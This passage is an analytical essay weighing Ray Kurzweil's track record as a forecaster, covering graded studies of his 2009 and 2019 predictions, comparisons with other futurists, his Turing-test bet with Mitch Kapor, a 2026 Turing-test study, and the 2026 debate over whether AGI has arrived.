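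Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless called 42% impressive, because many of the predictions were specific and some failed for that reason. One of these was that people would harvest unused computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. They also took the score as support for Kurzweil's model of exponential progress in computing. That goes too far, since most of the 172 statements can't have come from the model.

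A 1967 list by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener provides a rough comparison. It contained 100 innovations they thought very likely by the year 2000. Richard Albright had a panel grade the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and Albright used the average. About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate.

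This is close to Kurzweil's 42%, and Kahn and Wiener were looking 33 years ahead instead of ten. The comparison looks even worse for Kurzweil when subject is taken into account. Much of his chapter is about computers, and Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, against 50% or less in every other field. But one of the best-rated forecasts on the 1967 list was "Pervasive business use of computers", and Kurzweil would probably have scored much better if his predictions had been that general.

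Unlike Kurzweil, Kahn and Wiener also gave some indication of their confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts on the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, partly because they gave odds of one in six to five in six for a separate list of "less likely" innovations. If he is right, they were extremely overconfident.

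In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reviewed the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for having been right. The consultancy Arb Research collected and scored the predictions. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* uses only those that looked at least 30 years ahead and excludes ambiguous cases from its percentages. The following figures also exclude the undecided assessments of Kurzweil's predictions.

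| Forecaster | Years ahead | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, nine volunteers | 10 | 48% |
| Kurzweil, Youtopia | 10 | 34% |
| Clarke | 30 or more | 47% |
| Asimov | 30 or more | 44% |
| Heinlein | 30 or more | 32% |

Kurzweil's percentage falls within the same range as the novelists', but people with similar percentages can have very different records. Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction, meaning how far it departed from what people already expected. Among the difficult predictions, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. These ratings were guesses made in hindsight, and nobody made them for Kurzweil's statements in the 2013 test because the volunteers were told to ignore difficulty.

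Small differences in the table may also reflect who did the grading. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, used an AI model to extract Asimov's predictions from one article and score them on Arb's scale. Of the ten predictions that matched Arb's, the model gave only seven the same score as Arb's graders did.

Older studies found similar accuracy. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were coming true. Experts did hardly better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of technologies were less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves, which may be relevant to Kurzweil, since he often predicted how people would use a device as well as its existence. Karnofsky mentions two further studies with accuracy rates of 37% and 76%, so the results depend a good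 deal on what people are trying to predict.

Karnofsky concludes that people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but present them with far too much confidence. By that standard, 42% is respectable but fairly ordinary. A small part of the missing baseline may still exist. One of Armstrong's commenters read the book in high school when it came out, remembered noting in the margins which predictions seemed right, and offered to look for the copy.

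## The predictions for 2019 and the claim of AGI by 2029

In 2020 Armstrong divided the 1999 book's chapter on 2019 into 105 statements and sent them in random order to volunteers, who graded them on the same five-point scale as before. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 returned grades, and 24 of those graded every statement. They made 3,078 assessments, almost six times as many as in the 2013 test, so any one grader's quirks affect the results much less.

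Kurzweil did considerably worse this time.

| Assessment | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | just over 50% |

Most of the figures for 2019 are approximate because a commenter read them off Armstrong's chart. Without the undecided assessments, the share correct falls from 48% to about 27%. Before looking at the chart, the commenter wrote down a guess that 35–45% of the marks would be "false", but the actual share was higher.

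Part of the drop may come from a stricter rule about dates. The 2013 volunteers allowed two extra years, but *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* required predictions to be true in 2019 itself and instructed graders to ignore the effects of COVID-19. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most teaching would be remote, which was false in 2019 but true for much of 2020. Unlike most of the other failures, these two predictions might have been judged true with two extra years, though a commenter objected that Kurzweil was describing normal life rather than an emergency.

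Five statements received a unanimous "false". Kurzweil had predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images, and that people could be fooled about whether someone was physically present. He had also predicted that a virtual sense of touch would be fully convincing, that it would be popular for medical examinations and sex, and that people would often prefer it even with a human partner nearby. All five depend on much the same technology, so they are closer to one large mistake than five separate ones.

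The two best scores went to predictions about society. On a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), the prediction that an underclass would still exist averaged 1.3. The prediction that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while privacy remained a major political issue averaged 1.4. Armstrong argued that the two predictions were not trivial, since many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. But neither prediction follows from the law of accelerating returns.

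Armstrong strongly suspected that most people in 1999 would have predicted 2019 much less accurately than Kurzweil did. That may be true, but nobody has graded a comparable set of other people's predictions.

### Luu's 7%

In 2022, the programmer and blogger Dan Luu graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and found that 7% were correct. He was checking an article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who had repeated the 86% figure and cited the list as support. Luu graded the list as it stood when the article appeared.

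Luu also graded other futurists severely, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the trend forecaster Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu's list of predictions also differs from Armstrong's. An encyclopedia's editors are likely to pick striking predictions and leave out remarks such as the one about local roads, so Kurzweil could score low on their list and higher on the whole chapter. The 7% is therefore a poor estimate of his overall accuracy, but it suggests that his boldest predictions did worst.

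Luu attributes the failures to Kurzweil's assuming exponential growth almost everywhere and rounding the evidence up to fit. Life expectancy is the clearest case. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years the gain would exceed a year per year. Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, so it is weak evidence of how long people can live once their countries have caught up.

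By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his predicted date for what he calls longevity escape velocity from 2011 to 2029. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports that Kurzweil now expects to reach it around 2032, which is 21 years later than the date he gave 25 years earlier.

### Is he right, but ten years early?

Some readers think Kurzweil is right about the technology but about a decade too early with his dates. Members of a futurist forum have argued that his predictions for 2009 were mostly true by 2019, and on this view those for 2019 should be mostly true by 2029. One of Armstrong's commenters gave this a 15% chance, and gave a 25% chance that Kurzweil expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. In that case, 20 years of expected progress would take 40, and his predictions for 2019 would come true around 2039.

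Human-level AI would arrive in 2039 instead of 2029 if Kurzweil's predictions were ten years early, or in 2059 if progress were half as fast as he expected. Armstrong expected neither pattern to hold consistently. He added that most of the predictions stay true once they come true, so the score should rise with time anyway. A higher score in 2029 would therefore not by itself show that Kurzweil had been ten years early.

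Seven years after the target date, some of the predictions about AI look late rather than wrong. Kurzweil wrote that people would be starting to form relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. In May 2019, the blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) objected, fairly at the time, that talking to a video game character meant something like choosing one of five replies. Today people hold long conversations with chatbots, and some treat them as companions or tutors. Kurzweil also predicted that most computing would be devoted to neural networks and genetic algorithms. This is far more plausible for neural networks now than it was in 2019, but not for genetic algorithms.

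Kurzweil's 2019 predictions on other subjects still have not come true. Glasses and contact lenses are not the main way people communicate, convincing virtual touch is not widely available, and computers still use silicon chips instead of the lattices of carbon nanotubes he expected. He also predicted that life expectancy would be over 100 by 2019, but in the United States it was 78.9 that year. For this prediction to come true ten years late, American life expectancy would have to rise by more than 20 years by 2029.

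Even the price of computing, his best subject, has fallen more slowly than he predicted. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, he said the latest machine on his chart performed 135 billion calculations per second. If that is the figure for one dollar, as on the book's chart, $1,000 buys 135 trillion. He had expected $1,000 to buy 20 quadrillion around 2023, about 150 times more. At one doubling a year, his prediction was about seven years early.

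So shifting all his dates by the same number of years doesn't work, because the shift would be too small for medicine and virtual touch and may be too large for AI. *What does being on track for the predicted technological singularity mean* instead widens the dates, treating the predictions for 2019 as covering 2011 to 2029, but an 18-year window makes a forecast much easier to get right and much less useful.

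### What Kurzweil has claimed for 2029

Kurzweil now says that he predicted AGI for 2029 back in 1999. But in the 2029 chapter of his 1999 book, he predicted that computers would routinely pass apparently valid Turing tests while people still argued about whether machine intelligence equaled human intelligence in all its diversity. He thus expected the question of passing the test to be more or less settled by then, but not the question of general intelligence.

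He became more definite in 2002, when he made his bet with Mitch Kapor. In the essays accompanying the bet and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he treated a proper Turing test as a measure of human-level intelligence. In the book, he also predicted that the singularity would arrive in 2045. He uses the term to mean a merger of human and machine intelligence that enormously multiplies human abilities, which is a much larger claim than AGI or passing a Turing test. Years later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he still gave 2029 as the year computers would pass the test.

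Kurzweil kept the 2029 date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), but the calculation behind it seems to have changed. In 1999 he expected computers to match the brain's 20 quadrillion calculations per second around 2020, leaving several years to develop the software. He later told Science Friday he had calculated that computers would reach about a trillion calculations per second in 2029, which he thought was enough to match a human. If he meant a trillion per dollar, $1,000 would buy a quadrillion calculations per second, a twentieth of the old requirement.

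In January 2026 Kurzweil defined AGI as expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to connect insights across them, a standard no human meets. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying "I still predict 2029" and that people "really won't be convinced in 2026", though perhaps in 2027 or 2028. His prediction for 2029 has therefore grown from a machine that can pass for a person to one that knows more than any person.

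### The bet and the 2026 Turing test study

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 for charity in *Bet 1* of the Long Now Foundation's series of long-term wagers. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Kapor argued that a judge can ask about anything in human experience, which would be very hard for a computer to fake.

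*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out detailed rules that make the test demanding. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member chooses three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer. Each judge chats by text with the computer and each of the foils for two hours, making 24 hours of interviews in total. The judges then decide whether each of the four candidates is human or a machine, and rank them from least to most human.

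To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Its median rank must also equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three foils. If the computer were truly indistinguishable from the foils, its rank would be a matter of luck. It would then meet the second condition only about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. A session has at least three such trials, but the rules don't set how many the computer has to pass.

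Other rules favour Kurzweil. He can call for a session before 2029 if he raises the money, and a failed attempt doesn't lose him the bet. Still, he has been much stricter about what counts as a pass than he was when marking his own predictions for 2009. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, and Kurzweil refused to claim victory. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he published a transcript to show how weak the program was and expected a long run of dubious claims.

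Much stronger evidence came in May 2026, when the journal PNAS published *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to pick the human. The judges were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays research participants. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the person 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

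GPT-4.5 did this well only when the researchers told it to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When the instructions just explained the test and asked it to seem human, its score fell to 36%. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some kind of instructions. That seems fair, and the rules of the bet don't forbid a persona.

| | Jones and Bergen | The bet |
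|---|---|---|
| Judges | Students and paid online participants | Three people chosen by a committee |
| Candidates | One human and one machine | Three humans and one machine |
| Time | 5 or 15 minutes for both together | Two hours for each |
| Judge's task | Pick the human | Classify and rank all four |
| Pass mark | Not significantly below 50% | Two judges fooled, plus the ranking |

The length of the interviews is probably the most important difference. In a second experiment with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 won 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%. These results still count as a pass, but among Prolific participants LLaMa had won 65% of the five-minute games with the same persona. The extra ten minutes seem to have helped the judges a little, and judges under the bet would have two hours with each candidate.

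More skilled judges might also be more accurate. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge and reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for making a chatbot ignore its instructions, and a committee could choose judges who know such methods. But questions about human experience were among the least effective, which counts against Kapor's argument. Jones and Bergen suggest trying expert judges and tests lasting an hour or more.

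The bet still appears to be open. An April 2026 copy of its official page showed no winner, and the PNAS study didn't follow the bet's rules. In September 2025, 524 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85% (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). That seems reasonable, given that the best models available are now well ahead of those in the study.

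Passing the Turing test would not show that a machine was an AGI. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that the models passed partly by making mistakes as a person would. A machine with expert knowledge of thousands of fields would have to hide most of that knowledge to pass.

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

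On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Nvidia had sold OpenAI its chips. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Huang had already made the claim in March, months before Astra existed.

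The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) noted that neither man had defined AGI or given a test for it, and that researchers have no generally accepted test either. It therefore assessed Astra against the many tests that researchers have proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, it scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Its scores on AutomationBench (41.4%) and Agents' Last Exam (59.3%) were much less impressive.

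The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. That month, OpenAI also proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. As the AGI Society pointed out, if AGI means one system with the full range of human abilities, it is wrong to add up the achievements of several.

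The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks, and would accept success at eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* replied that several of Marcus's requirements look more like superintelligence. The criticism is fair, but it applies at least as well to Kurzweil's standard of expertise in thousands of fields.

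Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has long made a similar prediction, putting the chance of AGI by 2028 at roughly 50%. Three years before Kurzweil's date of 2029, people who follow the field closely disagree about whether AGI is already here, and by a modest definition his date may turn out to be too late.

### What his record says about 2029

Diamandis still promotes the 86% figure in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a 2026 newsletter post that also asks what the world will look like "when AGI arrives in 2029". In Armstrong's results, Kurzweil's 20-year predictions did worse than his 10-year ones, and most of the failures were things that had not happened yet. This suggests that someone who knew nothing else about AI should treat a 30-year prediction as very uncertain and expect it to come true late, if at all.

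A forecaster's record is most useful when there is little direct evidence, as in 1999. It is much less useful in 2026, when people know far more about AI and anyone can test the systems themselves. GPT-6 Astra's results are better evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2029 than Kurzweil's mistakes about virtual touch.

Kurzweil also deserves credit for standing by his 2029 date when it was unpopular. He recalls that hundreds of AI experts at a Stanford meeting agreed that human-level AI would come, but in 100 years instead of 30. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) also underestimated how fast AI would improve, as did AI experts, though by less. The forecasts that have come due looked only a few years ahead, but they show that Kurzweil's critics can't assume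 the cautious view was accurate.

Praising Kurzweil for this one date risks selection bias, which was his own complaint about Anissimov's seven failures. Among hundreds of predictions, a few should look brilliant by chance. But he has a better defence than usual here, because he singled out this prediction in advance by betting on it. If the stakes were even, the bet also suggests that he thought the prediction would probably come true. He gave no such indication of his confidence in any prediction in the chapter on 2009.

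Kurzweil's date for AGI may prove more accurate than his reasons for it. He expected researchers to scan the brain, work out how its regions process information and copy the methods in software. Developers of today's language models instead train artificial neural networks to predict text from enormous collections of writing, then improve them by rewarding good answers. They didn't have to reverse-engineer the brain, though early ideas about neurons influenced the networks. Kurzweil was right that the networks would need vast amounts of computing power. He could argue that the law of accelerating returns never depended on a particular method, but then the law can't explain why the date was 2029 instead of 2019 or 2045.

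Even if Kurzweil's prediction of AGI by 2029 clearly came true, it would change the estimate of his general accuracy very little. In Armstrong's model from 2012, five hits and four misses gave a mean of 6/11, or 54.5%. One more hit would make it 7/12, or 58.3%, and one more miss would make it 6/12, or 50%. The model counts AGI as one prediction, the same as disappearing cables. AGI matters much more, but a prediction's importance isn't evidence of the forecaster's reliability. A correct AGI forecast would be remarkable, but it would give only a slight reason to believe his prediction that ageing will be defeated by 2032.
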